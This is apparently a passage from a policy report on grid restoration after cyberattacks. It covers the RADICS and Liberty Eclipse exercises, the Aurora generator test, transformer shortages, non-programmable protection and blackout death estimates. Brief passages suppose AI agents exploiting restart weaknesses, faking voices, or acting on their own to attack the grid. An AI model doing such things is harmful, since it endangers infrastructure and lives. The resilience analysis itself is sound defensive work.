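The most detailed evidence on restoring power while an attacker is still in the network comes from RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems), a $118 million DARPA programme that Weiss ran until it ended in 2020. It aimed to restore electricity within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Perspecta Labs assists DARPA with simulated cyberattack on Plum Island*. Researchers built tools to identify the infected parts of a grid, isolate the healthy parts and diagnose the attack.

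RADICS held seven exercises, two in laboratories and five on Plum Island, a government-owned island off the tip of Long Island. A University of Illinois team led work on the test grid, which was separate from the island's normal supply and had live overhead lines and miniature substations in trailers. The lines ran at 13.2 kilovolts (Sobczak, 2018, *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test*). In CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats*, an engineer on the project said the grid had 40 or 50 breakers.

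More than 100 people took part in the seven-day exercise in November 2018. Grid operators from real utilities ran two fictional ones, Utility A and Utility B. Researchers from seven groups helped them, and another team played the attackers. In the scenario, the power had been out for a month and the backup batteries were dead. The energy secretary had ordered Utility B to keep one old laboratory building supplied no matter what. Fan-driven inflatable figures on top of the building moved as long as it had power.

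Utility B's staff assumed that they couldn't trust their computers, so they first restored power to the building by sending people to work the switches by hand, as Ukrainian crews had done. Operators then used a diesel generator to build a cranking path from Utility A. By the sixth day they had synchronised the two utilities but were struggling to keep them stable. That afternoon the organisers released software that wiped data, and the defenders had to rebuild much of their network configuration. Utility B also went down. Defense One's *Pentagon Researchers Test 'Worst-Case Scenario' Attack on US Power Grid* (2018) reports that the building had power again by the end of the seventh day.

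The researchers defending the grid lost a whole day investigating an anomaly in how it was running, which they had mistaken for a cyberattack. Rain grounded a balloon meant to detect which lines were live. The tools often needed their inventors to adjust them, which meant waiting an hour or two for the ferry. Weiss told Defense One that in a real blackout the wait might be days, because there would be too few experts.

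Some of the attackers' most effective tricks were simple. In one exercise they dimmed the screen of a working device, and crews wasted time troubleshooting it because they thought it was dead. In others they made closed breakers look open, or disabled a web page that operators used to check their equipment. On one occasion, the grid collapsed again moments after the defenders restored it.

Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the exercises generally began with failure and improved as utility staff and cybersecurity specialists learned to work together. At first, one shift operator told the "cyber nerds" to keep their hands off. By the last exercise, in October 2020, volunteers from utilities and the National Guard were running the tools themselves. That exercise included three utilities, which had to agree on how to feed power to each other. DARPA concluded that the tools could catch threats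 on the grid, but not that they could restore a region in seven days.

### Why the results may not carry over

The success in 2018 is weak evidence that real utilities could meet the seven-day goal, because the organisers controlled the difficulty. Whenever the defenders did well, the attackers tried something harder, and they had prepared about ten days of attacks for a seven-day exercise. Defense One judged that the defenders were almost bound to succeed by a narrow margin. The design was sensible for Weiss's purpose, which was to find the limits of the tools.

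The test grid was also tiny. It had at least two participants for every breaker, a ratio no utility could match across a state. It ran at 13.2 kilovolts, so operators didn't have to deal with the high voltages that long transmission lines cause, and they had no cold 500-megawatt steam plant to start. The participants knew an attack was coming and had specialised equipment with them. The exercise was harder in one respect, because few real restarts would begin after a month without power.

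The exercises are better evidence of which tasks go wrong. Misread screens, false alarms and a shortage of experts would all be worse on a larger grid. Skills also fade without practice, and Lynn worried that this would happen to the participants after the programme ended.

### Liberty Eclipse and GridEx

The Energy Department has since turned the Plum Island exercises into a training programme, Liberty Eclipse, and held the first full-scale exercise in 2022. *DOE trains utilities, protection teams to defend the grid on Plum Island* (Huffman, 2026) describes a recent five-day exercise with more than 300 participants on the island. Three teams defended live substations against attackers who ranged from noisy amateurs to skilled intruders trying to cause a particular physical effect. Utilities helped design the island's grid to resemble their own and used their normal security tools, so the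 exercise tested ordinary defences better than RADICS had. Participants praised the training, but Huffman, who writes for the national laboratory that helps run it, gives no restoration times, so outsiders can't tell whether crews have become faster since 2018.

GridEx, which NERC holds every two years, involves far more organisations but doesn't switch real power. More than 370 took part in November 2025, 48 percent more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025). They practised their emergency plans for two days, and senior officials held a discussion on the third. The scenario included drones, military threats and a sporting event, as RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) reports.

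NERC published the lessons in March 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists three recommendations. Military bases and utilities should develop a shared understanding of defence sites' electricity needs. Governments should identify legal ways to counter drones. And the regional coordinators who oversee the grid need better communication, in a large emergency, with the council through which industry leaders work with the government.

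Communication problems have come up in each of the last three exercises. HSToday's *GridExVI Finds Communications Challenges That Could Cripple Response to Attacks* reports that participants in 2021 found communication was "severely strained" and could "essentially halt the grid restoration process". After the 2023 exercise, NERC recommended looking for better ways to send critical data between control centres. The scenarios differed, so communication may have improved between exercises, but evidently problems remain.

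### Keeping control rooms, crews and power plants in touch

During a restart, control room operators have to contact the black-start units, the plants those units will start, the crews at substations and the neighbouring control rooms. Many utilities depend on telephone and internet companies for some of these communications. Those companies need electricity, and the utility may need their networks to restore it.

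All eight organisations in FERC's study had backup communications, such as satellite phones or radios. They worried that satellite links would be congested in an emergency, and that the delay on the line makes conversation harder. They also expected mobile networks to be overloaded. Utilities in the study could talk to field crews over their own radio systems, which don't depend on an outside company.

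These backups also need power. All eight had generators at their control centres and main communication sites, but their substations typically had batteries designed to last at least eight hours. The eight expected a full restoration to take more than a day, and longer without SCADA. Some had installed permanent generators at every substation on their restoration paths. One pointed out that fuel might not arrive if the delivery trucks were behind garage doors that need electricity to open.

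Planners can calculate how much backup energy each site needs. For example, a radio relay that draws 200 watts uses 1.6 kilowatt-hours in eight hours and 33.6 kilowatt-hours in a week. Running it for a week on batteries alone would take 21 times the usual eight-hour capacity, so a small generator or some solar panels would probably be cheaper.

Emergency equipment also has to be easy to use. Janak and colleagues built a chat system for the Plum Island teams, but the teams ended up using an application they already knew. A utility should probably have its crews use the backup radios in routine work, so they don't have to learn them during a blackout.

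### What AI changes on each side

A restart gives an attacker new ways in, such as temporary passwords, borrowed laptops and visiting contractors. An AI agent could try each one within minutes after it appears. It is reasonable to expect an agent to get back in quickly during a restoration, but no published test has pitted one against defenders rebuilding the network.

AI can also imitate a familiar voice, which makes forged orders more convincing. Published accounts of Plum Island describe false data and misleading screens, not faked voices, so we can learn little from them about how crews would cope with faked voices. Crews can verify an order by calling back on a known number or asking for a one-time code from a printed sheet. Either check takes a few seconds per order, and utilities should require one even when crews are in a hurry.

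Defenders have demonstrated narrower uses of machine learning. On Plum Island, the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association tested GridState, a system that learns what normal network traffic looks like and flags anything unusual. Craig Miller, the association's chief scientist, writes in T&D World that GridState detects potential breaches in minutes. Perspecta Labs, a defence contractor, tested a sensor that picks up a controller's faint radio emissions and uses machine learning to check whether the controller is running its normal software. An attacker would find the result hard to fake, because the sensor doesn't rely on data reported by the controller.

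Planning software has also improved, though much of it uses physics and optimisation rather than AI. According to DARPA, a program from Carnegie Mellon University cut the time to build a working model of the grid from several days to minutes or seconds on a standard laptop. A later version, *SUGAR-R* (2019), uses local measurements to keep a current map of each restored segment and simulates it, including its frequency, without SCADA. According to SoS-VO's *A Fresh Look at Restoring Power to the Grid*, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories added a model of how operators make decisions when they don't know the state of every generator and line. That is more realistic than assuming they have perfect information, because an attacker would make sure they don't.

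Current AI agents could probably compare thousands of settings files with approved copies, search logs for an intruder and prepare clean software for each controller, since they already do similar work elsewhere. Energy Department officials said in November 2026 that AI is helping to find weaknesses in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026). That is useful preparation, but it isn't evidence that AI can speed up a restart while an attacker is still in the network.

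False alarms will limit the benefit of tools that detect infected controllers. Suppose a region has 10,000 controllers and 100 are infected. A tool that catches 95 percent of the infected ones and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others produces 293 alarms, of which 198 are false. If a team needs four hours to clear each false alarm, 20 teams would spend about 40 hours on them. AI could shorten that by doing the first round of checks. But the tool also misses five infected controllers, and one may be enough for the attacker to return.

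A defender's AI has to run on computers inside the isolated network, because a cloud service may be out of reach and connecting to it would reopen the network. The AI is also another system that an intruder could corrupt. Until utilities have tested such tools in live exercises, they should let the tools read data and suggest steps, but leave the switching to people.

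## Replacing equipment the attack has destroyed

A black start can only restart equipment that still works. If an attack has wrecked a plant's generator, start-up power from another plant won't help.

The size of the loss depends on where the damage is. Suppose a region has ten 500-megawatt plants. If the attack ruins one generator, the region loses a tenth of its capacity. If it ruins the transformers at a substation that carries the output of three plants, the region loses 30 percent, even though all ten plants can still run. Power lines are less of a worry because utilities rebuild towers and poles after every big storm. The National Academies think an attack on lines is unlikely to cause a long outage.

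### The Aurora test

The best-known evidence that a cyberattack can break heavy machinery is the 2007 Aurora test at Idaho National Laboratory. Engineers repeatedly disconnected a diesel generator from the grid and reconnected it when the two were out of step. The grid is far stronger than one generator, so each reconnection wrenched the generator's shaft back into step.

The strain depends on how far apart the two sides are in their cycles:

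voltage across the breaker = 2 × normal voltage × sin(angle ÷ 2)

When the two sides of an open breaker are 10 degrees out of phase, the voltage across it is about 17 percent of normal. At 180 degrees it is twice normal, and the current surge when the breaker closes is more than eleven times as large as at 10 degrees.

Zeller (2011), in *Common Questions and Answers Addressing the Aurora Vulnerability*, reports jolts of up to five times normal torque. Pieces of the coupling between engine and generator flew off, and after more than a dozen jolts the room filled with smoke. The engine was beyond repair. Instruments on the surrounding grid registered nothing unusual, so operators might not notice such an attack until a machine failed.

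The attack took three minutes, but according to Waltman in *Aurora*, the test took almost a year to plan and the project cost over $2 million. The generator was also small. Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* gives its rating as 2.8 megavolt-amperes, less than a hundredth of what a 500-megawatt plant needs.

Engineers still argue about whether the test was fair. Zeller, who worked for the relay manufacturer Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, writes that as part of the simulated attack, the team disabled the synchronism check, which stops a breaker from closing out of step. He adds that the engine had no vibration or overspeed limits. POWER Magazine's *What You Need to Know (and Don't) About the AURORA Vulnerability*, which the control-system consultant Joe Weiss co-wrote, contends that nobody disabled the check. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora*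 adds that vibration sensors were also on.

Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Zeller argues that good use of existing relays is usually enough, while Weiss and his co-authors want utilities to install separate devices. Planners don't have to settle what happened in 2007, because an intruder who can change a relay's settings can switch off the synchronism check inside it either way. That check therefore needs a backup the intruder can't reach.

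NERC warned utilities about Aurora in 2007 and issued a stronger recommendation in October 2010. According to *Mitigation of the AURORA Threat Through Protection and Control Engineering Practice* (2011), by the power industry's research institute EPRI, nearly 1,900 companies had to report their progress every six months but didn't have to make any. EPRI found that most utility protection staff knew little about the threat. In 2013 POWER Magazine counted only two utilities installing the special devices. Weiss was still calling for action in Control Global's *Aurora is being ignored despite attacks and incidents* (2020).

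Breakers also close out of step by accident. *A Tale of Two Out-of-Phase Synchronizing Events at BC Hydro* (2022) describes a case in Canada in which a generator tripped just after a crew closed a breaker. The crew found a software error in the generator's governor and blamed it for the trip. They thought the two sides of the breaker might have been slightly out of phase when it closed, but did not consider that they could have been 180 degrees apart. If specialists on site can misread an accident, staff in a blackout could miss sabotage and restart a generator with a cracked shaft.

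### Can a cyberattack destroy a transformer?

Large transformers are harder to wreck through a computer than generators are. They have no shaft to twist, and overloads heat them slowly. A transformer's windings give off 2.25 times as much heat at one and a half times their rated current, but the thousands of gallons of oil around them can take hours to warm up. Many transformers also have temperature and pressure switches that can trip a breaker through a plain wire, without going through a computer.

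Current surges are more dangerous. Zeller notes that they make the windings flex, which shortens a transformer's life and may cause it to fail. A nearby short circuit can do the same if the relays don't clear it, and Dragos thinks the attackers in Ukraine in 2016 may have been counting on that.

Several official bodies take seriously the risk that cyberattacks could destroy grid equipment. *DOE Could Better Support Industry Efforts to Ensure Adequate Transformer Reserves* (2023), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, lists cyberattacks among the things that can damage transformers but gives no example. Scientific American describes an exercise in which hackers destroyed half a dozen devices that keep voltage steady on long lines, and a whole western state lost power for several weeks. But the exercise's designers chose that outcome, so it is not evidence that hackers could achieve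 it.

Stockton is more worried about drones than malware. He expects utilities to remove malware and restore their control systems fairly quickly, but he thinks that if drones destroyed many large transformers, it could take many weeks or even months to get critical substations running again. The National Academies likewise warn that a carefully planned physical attack on substations and their transformers could cut off grid power to large regions for weeks or even months.

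The record so far also suggests that physical attacks are a greater danger to transformers than cyberattacks. In 2013, attackers did more than $15 million of damage at a California substation, although no customers lost power. In 2022, an attack on two North Carolina substations cut off power to about 45,000 customers. None of the cyberattacks on power grids described earlier destroyed a transformer.

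Planners should expect malware to ruin some generators, especially at plants with weak protection, and perhaps a few transformers. Malware alone seems much less likely to destroy dozens of transformers in one night, because the attacker would have to defeat several kinds of protection at every site. AI could do much of the planning that took the Aurora team almost a year, but some of the protection, such as pressure switches, can't be reprogrammed. An attacker with drones wouldn't have to defeat this protection, since most large transformers stand in the open.

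### Making, moving and installing a transformer

A large power transformer can cost as much as $10 million. Engineers first have to match its voltages and electrical properties to the substation. The factory winds copper coils around a steel core, dries and seals them, and tests the result. Workers then drain the oil and remove the outer parts for shipping, but the rest can still weigh hundreds of tons. It travels by ship, by special railcar or on a trailer with dozens of axles, along a route where every bridge can bear the weight. GAO puts the cost of the move at hundreds of thousands of dollars. At the substation, crews clear away the wreck, check the foundation, reassemble the transformer, refill it with oil and test it again.

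Most of the wait for replacement equipment today is for a factory production slot. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* gives average lead times from a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm Wood Mackenzie. The table also gives a gas turbine figure from a report cited in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026).

| Equipment | Wait for a new one |
|---|---|
| Switchgear (breakers and switches) | 44 weeks |
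| Large power transformer | 128 weeks |
| Transformer that connects a power plant to the grid | 144 weeks |
| Gas turbine | Up to 7 years |

Later figures are no better. pv magazine (2026) cites PwC analysts who report waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers, and Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid* (2026) reports that orders can take more than three years. Trapnell's *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (2026) describes a Johns Hopkins study that puts the typical wait at over two years, up from about six months four years earlier. In a high-demand scenario, the United States would be nearly 15 percent short of transformers by 2030.

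Replacement parts are also scarce. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated terminals where lines enter a transformer. A transformer with a shattered bushing could therefore stand idle for two years, even if its windings are intact, unless the utility has a spare.

Patrick Tarver, a broker, disputes that there is a shortage. He told POWER Magazine that he could deliver a substation transformer of any voltage within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings. He earns his living from such sales, and the magazine found the claim hard to check, but about a year may be a fair guess for a utility that the government moves to the front of the queue.

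Moving ahead of other buyers in the factory queue works only while few utilities need to do it. Suppose an attack destroys 200 large transformers and utilities find 40 spares that fit. After a year, factories begin delivering five replacements a month. At that rate, the remaining 160 take 32 months, so the last substation waits 44 months in total. If the attack had destroyed only 40, the spares would have covered the loss and no utility would have had to wait for a factory.

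Reliance on imports makes replacement harder to plan. Wood Mackenzie estimated that imports would provide 80 percent of American power transformers in 2025, and a war could interrupt shipping. Manufacturers are building more plants in the United States. Siemens Energy expects to start production in Charlotte, North Carolina, in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy plans to have the country's largest factory for these transformers running in Virginia by 2028.

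### Sharing spares

American utilities have several programs for sharing spare transformers, but these are too small for a nationwide attack. The oldest, the Spare Transformer Equipment Program (STEP), dates from 2006, according to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Grid Assurance LLC to Offer Resiliency Subscriptions to Major Utilities* (2016). Members have to sell a spare to another member after a terrorist attack, but only if the president has made a formal declaration. T&D World notes that each member often has to offer just one transformer. With 50 members, that would make 50 transformers, many of them the wrong voltage for a given substation. The declaration might also come late if nobody knew who was behind the attack, or if the attacker was an AI acting on its own.

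A second scheme, RESTORE, covers any event that does major damage to the transmission grid. ReliabilityFirst's *Long Lead Time Spare Equipment* (2021) explains that its members commit to owning and maintaining spares and selling them to one another. Grid Assurance, a company founded by several utilities, keeps its own spares in warehouses and sells them to subscribers.

The government considered a national reserve but decided in 2017 to support the industry's sharing schemes instead. Officials and utilities told GAO that a federal reserve would suffer from the lack of standard designs and could worsen the shortage by competing with utilities for factory slots. The National Academies add that utilities might cut their own stocks if they expected the government to supply spares. GAO found in 2023 that the Energy Department still had no plan for getting small utilities, which can least afford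 a spare, into the sharing schemes.

Flexible transformers would let a small reserve replace more of the destroyed units. In March 2013 the Department of Homeland Security and industry partners moved three compact 345-kilovolt units from St. Louis to Houston and had them running in a substation in less than a week. The roads were open and the crews were ready, so that time is a best case. The National Academies called for more of these transformers in 2017, as an earlier panel had in 2012.

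### Getting by without the transformer

While they wait for replacement equipment, operators can send power around the damaged substation over other lines, if those lines have spare capacity. Utilities can also bring in a mobile substation on a flatbed trailer, but its transformer is usually much smaller than the one it temporarily replaces.

Suppose a substation serves a peak demand of 600 megawatts through three 300-megawatt transformers. If it loses one, the other two can carry the full load. If it loses two, the utility can supply 350 megawatts with the remaining transformer and a 50-megawatt mobile unit. That may be enough for everyone at night, but at peak times the utility would have to rotate outages, with each customer getting power about 58 percent of the time. Hospitals could stay on throughout if the utility can switch their lines separately.

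Ukraine has improvised in this way on a large scale. Russia began striking its substations with missiles and drones in October 2022. On 23 November a wave of strikes blacked out most of the country and disconnected its nuclear plants, but crews reconnected the plants within about two days. Over the winter, crews routed power around wrecked substations and installed spare and donated transformers, while utilities rationed electricity on a schedule. By April 2023 Ukraine could export power again.

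In the spring of 2024 Russia concentrated its attacks on Ukraine's power plants and knocked out about 9 gigawatts of capacity. Long rolling outages returned that summer. Crews can often reroute power around a destroyed transformer, but they can't make up for a lost generator unless another plant has spare capacity.

American utilities might not do as well as Ukraine did in its first winter of war. The war had cut Ukraine's demand by roughly a third, which freed capacity on its power lines. Ukraine could also import electricity from the European Union, and dozens of countries sent equipment. If an attack hit the whole United States at once, fewer outsiders could help, and American utilities have less experience working under attack. Stockton suggests that they disperse equipment, as Ukraine did, so that an attacker has to hit more targets.

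### When thousands of controllers fail together

Relays and other digital controllers are far cheaper to replace than transformers. At $5,000 each, 2,000 relays would cost as much as one $10 million transformer. They are also easier to move, since a technician can carry a relay in a car. A utility can usually replace a few from its own stock within days.

An attack that ruined thousands of relays could leave utilities short of both spares and staff to install them. Suppose 5,000 relays need replacing, and a team needs eight hours to install one, load its settings and test it. With 100 teams working ten hours a day, the job takes 40 days if there are enough spares. If the utilities have only 2,000, they run out on day 16 and all have to order more from the same few manufacturers.

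Outside technicians can give only limited help at first. The National Academies explain that control systems differ so much between utilities that a visitor can copy a disk but needs time to learn the system before doing harder work. Staff also have to decide whether to repair or replace each device. A repaired controller may still contain malware, while a new one may have the wrong settings, and in a relay, wrong settings could be just as dangerous as malware.

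Crews can save a lot of time by replacing relays first. A substation can run without the devices that carry data to the control room if somebody is on site to operate it, and the Polish wind farms kept generating after attackers ruined theirs. But energising a line that has no working relay could damage the equipment at each end. If spare relays are scarce, utilities should save them for the cranking paths and the largest transformers, and leave less important lines switched off.

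### Protection that an attacker can't reprogram

The most reliable safeguards have no data connection. Several of those in the table come from Zeller and EPRI.

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What it costs or gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Second synchronism-check relay with no data connection | Closing a breaker out of step when an intruder controls the main relay | Another device at each breaker, and a site visit for every change |
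| Timer that delays closing | Rapid opening and closing of a breaker | Slower return of lines after brief faults, unless engineers exempt them |
| Fuses, pressure switches and mechanical overspeed trips | Damage from short circuits, overheating or excessive speed | Regular inspection by hand, occasional false trips, and little record of what happened |
| Lock or switch that blocks remote changes to settings | An intruder disabling a relay from a distance | A crew has to visit to adjust anything |
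| Spare transformers and relays | A wait of years for a factory | Up to $10 million for each large transformer, plus storage and upkeep |

The small devices are cheap. POWER Magazine said an Aurora protection device cost less than a few thousand dollars and estimated that a utility with 20 substations would need 10 to 80. At $3,000 each, 80 would cost $240,000 before installation. Some utilities hesitated because one utility's study had suggested that the devices could make the grid less reliable, presumably by disconnecting customers when nothing was wrong. The two utilities that installed them in 2013 wanted to show that this would not happen.

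A synchronism check has to cover every breaker that can join two parts of the grid, because a check at the generator alone leaves the other breakers unprotected. Zeller also wants it to apply to the manual switches in the substation, because a tired crew could otherwise reconnect a generator out of sync by mistake, as the Aurora team did deliberately.

Locking relay settings so that crews must change them on site costs more in labour than in hardware. If a utility has 1,000 relays and each visit takes three hours, one round of changes takes 3,000 hours of crew time. Engineers could make the same changes remotely in a few days if the settings were unlocked. Locks can also hinder a restart, because relays set for a strong grid may fail to detect a short circuit in a small island. A sensible compromise is to store two approved groups of settings in each relay, one for normal operation and one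 for a restart, and let the crew choose between them with a switch on the panel.

Older electromechanical relays have no software, and POWER Magazine notes that an attacker can tamper with them only on site. They need regular calibration and can't record what happened during a fault, so few utilities would go back to them everywhere. A utility would lose much less by keeping a simple one as a backup on each of its most important transformers.

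Spare transformers are the most expensive item in the table, but they could also replace transformers lost to drones, storms or old age. Fifty at $10 million each would cost $500 million, or a little over $3 for each American electricity customer. Buying them now would take factory slots from new power plants and data centres, so a reserve would have to grow slowly. Utilities should store the spares away from the substations they are meant for, since a single drone attack could otherwise destroy both a transformer and its replacement.

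## Estimating how much damage these measures would prevent

Nobody can measure how much damage islands or a faster restart would prevent in an attack that hasn't happened, but a simple calculation shows which assumptions matter. The inputs are illustrative, and planners should replace them with figures for their own region.

### Unserved energy with and without islands

Suppose an attack blacks out a region that uses 100 gigawatts, a little over a fifth of average US demand. Crews restore power at a steady rate over 14 days, so on average half the load is off during that time:

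unserved energy = load lost × hours until full restoration ÷ 2

The loss comes to 100 × 336 ÷ 2 = 16,800 gigawatt-hours. Islands can reduce it by keeping some customers supplied and by sending start-up power to nearby plants that have shut down.

| Load the islands keep | Days to restore the rest | Unserved energy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 16,800 gigawatt-hours | None |
| 20 percent | 14 | 13,440 gigawatt-hours | 20 percent |
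| 40 percent | 14 | 10,080 gigawatt-hours | 40 percent |
| None | 7 | 8,400 gigawatt-hours | 50 percent |
| 40 percent | 7 | 5,040 gigawatt-hours | 70 percent |

Planners shouldn't count on the last row. Most of the islands that formed in the Northeast in 2003 collapsed. If restoration takes 14 days either way, islands that have an even chance of keeping 40 percent of the load and otherwise collapse save no more on average than islands certain to keep 20 percent.

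Restoring power in half the time would prevent more damage than islands that keep 40 percent of the load running. Utilities can also prepare for faster restoration without first settling who may order the grid to be split into islands.

Real restorations start slowly, so the loss is larger than the formula gives. Spain's restoration took 18.5 hours, and the first seven brought back only a fifth of demand. If the example region followed the same pattern over 14 days, it would lose about 19,800 gigawatt-hours.

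### When the attack destroys equipment

If the attack also destroys transformers that supply 5 percent of the load, and replacing them takes a year, those customers would go without 5 gigawatts × 8,760 hours = 43,800 gigawatt-hours. That is more than two and a half times the loss from the two-week blackout. Even losing 2 percent of the load for a year would slightly exceed the blackout's total.

If crews restore the other 95 gigawatts over 14 days, the total loss is 59,760 gigawatt-hours. Islands that keep 40 gigawatts and halve the restoration time would prevent 11,340 gigawatt-hours of that loss, or 19 percent.

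Crews would probably restore power to some of the affected customers in less than a year. If they reconnected four-fifths of the 5 gigawatts after 30 days, using other lines, mobile substations and spare transformers, the loss from destroyed equipment would fall from 43,800 to 11,640 gigawatt-hours. That reduction is nearly three times as large as the savings from the islands and the faster restart combined.

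This is a strong argument for spending early on spares, rerouting plans and protection that an intruder can't reprogram, but it depends on how likely such destruction is. If only one attack in ten destroyed that much equipment, the expected loss from destruction would be 4,380 gigawatt-hours per attack, about a quarter of the loss from the blackout. The two expected losses would be equal if the chance of destruction were 38 percent. An attack using malware alone seems unlikely to have that high a chance of destroying so much equipment, but one by a state that also used drones might.

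### Ten islands with the same flaw

Suppose a grid has split into ten islands, and each has an 80 percent chance of surviving the attack. On average, eight survive, whether the islands fail independently or together. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is 0.2 to the tenth power, or about one in ten million. If they all have the same flaw, so that they survive or fail together, that chance is one in five.

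The same average can mean different losses, because an island that goes dark can recover faster if a neighbour still has power. Suppose each island carries 10 gigawatts, and restoration takes 7 days with a neighbour's help and 14 days without. The expected loss is about 1,680 gigawatt-hours if the islands fail independently and 3,360 if they fail together.

Using different equipment in different islands reduces this risk. If five islands use one manufacturer's relays and five use another's, and the two designs share no flaws, the chance of losing all ten falls from one in five to one in 25. With a third manufacturer it falls to one in 125. But buying from more manufacturers doesn't help if their products all contain the same software library, or if every island uses the same remote-access service.

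A partly shared weakness is nearly as bad. If there is a 10 percent chance that one flaw brings down every island, and the islands otherwise fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is almost exactly 10 percent, however well engineers have protected each one against other failures. Since AI models are getting better at finding software flaws, planners should examine shared equipment before making small improvements to individual islands.

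### How many people die in a blackout

Researchers usually estimate deaths from a blackout by comparing the number of people who died with the number expected without it. This method counts deaths that no doctor linked to the power cut, but random variation and bad weather also affect the estimate.

New York City was without power for a little over a day in August 2003. Anderson and Bell (2012) found about 90 more deaths than expected from records for 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather and season. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent and deaths from disease by 25 percent. A review, *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, lists possible reasons, including climbing stairs when lifts had stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

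The Texas health department counted 246 deaths from the February 2021 storm, using death certificates, reporting forms and checks of informal reports, according to Svitek (2022). BuzzFeed News (2021) compared one week's deaths with the trend from 2015 to 2019, subtracted COVID-19 deaths, and estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range from 426 to 978. Some of these people might have died from the cold even if the power had stayed on.

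Using a model trained on daily deaths from 2010 to 2024, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain (range 28 to 300) over three days after the April 2025 blackout. They found no clear excess in Portugal, or in Spain over the full week. The weekly figure may reflect some very frail people dying a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. In New York, by contrast, the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of the month.

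| Blackout | Estimated deaths | Deaths per million residents |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About 90 | 11 |
| Texas, 2021, official count | 246 | 8 |
| Texas, 2021, excess deaths | 702 | 24 |
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 4 |

The Spanish figure is the least certain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and reached a similar estimate of 147 excess deaths, but with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. Eleven of the other 161 three-day periods it examined had a larger excess, so chance could explain much of the estimated increase.

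Suppose 80 million people live in the example region. Without these measures, the blackout is equivalent to seven full days without power for everyone. At 4 to 11 deaths per million people a day, about 2,200 to 6,200 people would die. If islands kept 40 percent of the load and crews gradually restored the rest over a week, about 700 to 1,800 people would die. These figures assume that every day is as deadly as the first.

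### Why longer blackouts are more dangerous

Later days of a blackout are likely to be worse, because people and institutions start with reserves that run out, some within minutes or hours. In 2003, New York buildings with more than six floors lost the pumps that supply drinking water to their upper floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. A home oxygen machine stops when its battery is empty.

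Other reserves last for days. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* reports that 58 percent of New Yorkers in a city survey had a flashlight and three days of food and water. Waterworks and hospitals may also run out of generator fuel, so people could be drinking contaminated water just when hospitals can no longer treat them. Perishable food spoils, and people run out of prescription medicine.

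Suppose reserves last three days, during which 10 people per million die each day, and the daily toll then triples. A three-day blackout kills 30 people per million. A 14-day blackout kills 360, twelve times as many, although it lasts less than five times as long. Ending it after seven days reduces the toll to 150, so halving the duration prevents 58 percent of the deaths.

Puerto Rico shows that outside help can prevent such a rise. Hurricane Maria cut off power in September 2017, and large parts of the island had none for months. *THE GRAVE YARD DOESN’T LIE* (2021), a reposted news article, cites an estimate by George Washington University researchers of 2,975 excess deaths through February 2018. That is roughly 900 deaths per million in a population of about 3.3 million, but only about six per million a day, a lower daily rate than New York's in 2003.

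Power returned to parts of Puerto Rico during those months, and ships and aircraft brought supplies. If an attack blacked out a whole interconnection, unaffected regions might be too far away to send as much. The argument that harm would grow rapidly therefore relies more on what is known about reserves of water, fuel and food than on death counts from past blackouts.

### Supplying critical loads first

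Planners can save lives by choosing which customers keep their power, even if total unserved energy stays the same. Suppose hospitals, water works, nursing homes and other critical loads use 10 of the region's 100 gigawatts, and cutting their power causes 80 percent of the deaths. Suppose also that islands can supply 20 gigawatts.

If the islands supply a random fifth of customers, they reduce both unserved energy and deaths by 20 percent. If they supply the critical loads first and give the other 10 gigawatts to everyone else, unserved energy falls by the same amount, but deaths fall by about 82 percent. This estimate assumes that critical loads account for 80 percent of deaths, which is a guess. If they accounted for only 30 percent, serving them first would still prevent about 38 percent of deaths.

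Nursing homes have the best-documented case for priority in receiving power. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma, mortality within a week was about 25 percent higher among residents of Florida nursing homes that lost power than among residents of those that did not. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* reports that 231 of 1,174 Texas nursing homes lost power or water in 2021, and that these homes also had higher death rates.

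The list of priority customers has to include the services that critical sites rely on, such as water for hospitals. A 2018 federal advisory study, summarised in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026), found that planners know too little about how long different services can run without electricity.

Supplying hospitals first would not keep people warm at home, where many of those at risk are. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that of the 246 deaths in the Texas count, 161 were from hypothermia and 25 were from illnesses that worsened, for example because dialysis or oxygen treatment stopped. In New York, 7.6 percent of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, far too many for a utility to supply one by one. Cities also need heated or cooled shelters with power for medical equipment, and a way to bring people to them.

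### The Lloyd's scenario

The insurance market Lloyd’s, in *Business Blackout* (2015), worked with the University of Cambridge to estimate the cost of a cyberattack on the US grid. In their scenario, malware damages 50 large generators one July by forcing them out of step, much as in the Aurora test. A cascade follows, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. lose power. There are three versions:

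| Version | Generators damaged | Time until 90 percent have power | Unserved energy | Cost to the US economy over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 50 | 2 weeks | 7,200 gigawatt-hours | $243 billion |
| Middle | 50 | 3 weeks | 21,000 gigawatt-hours | $544 billion |
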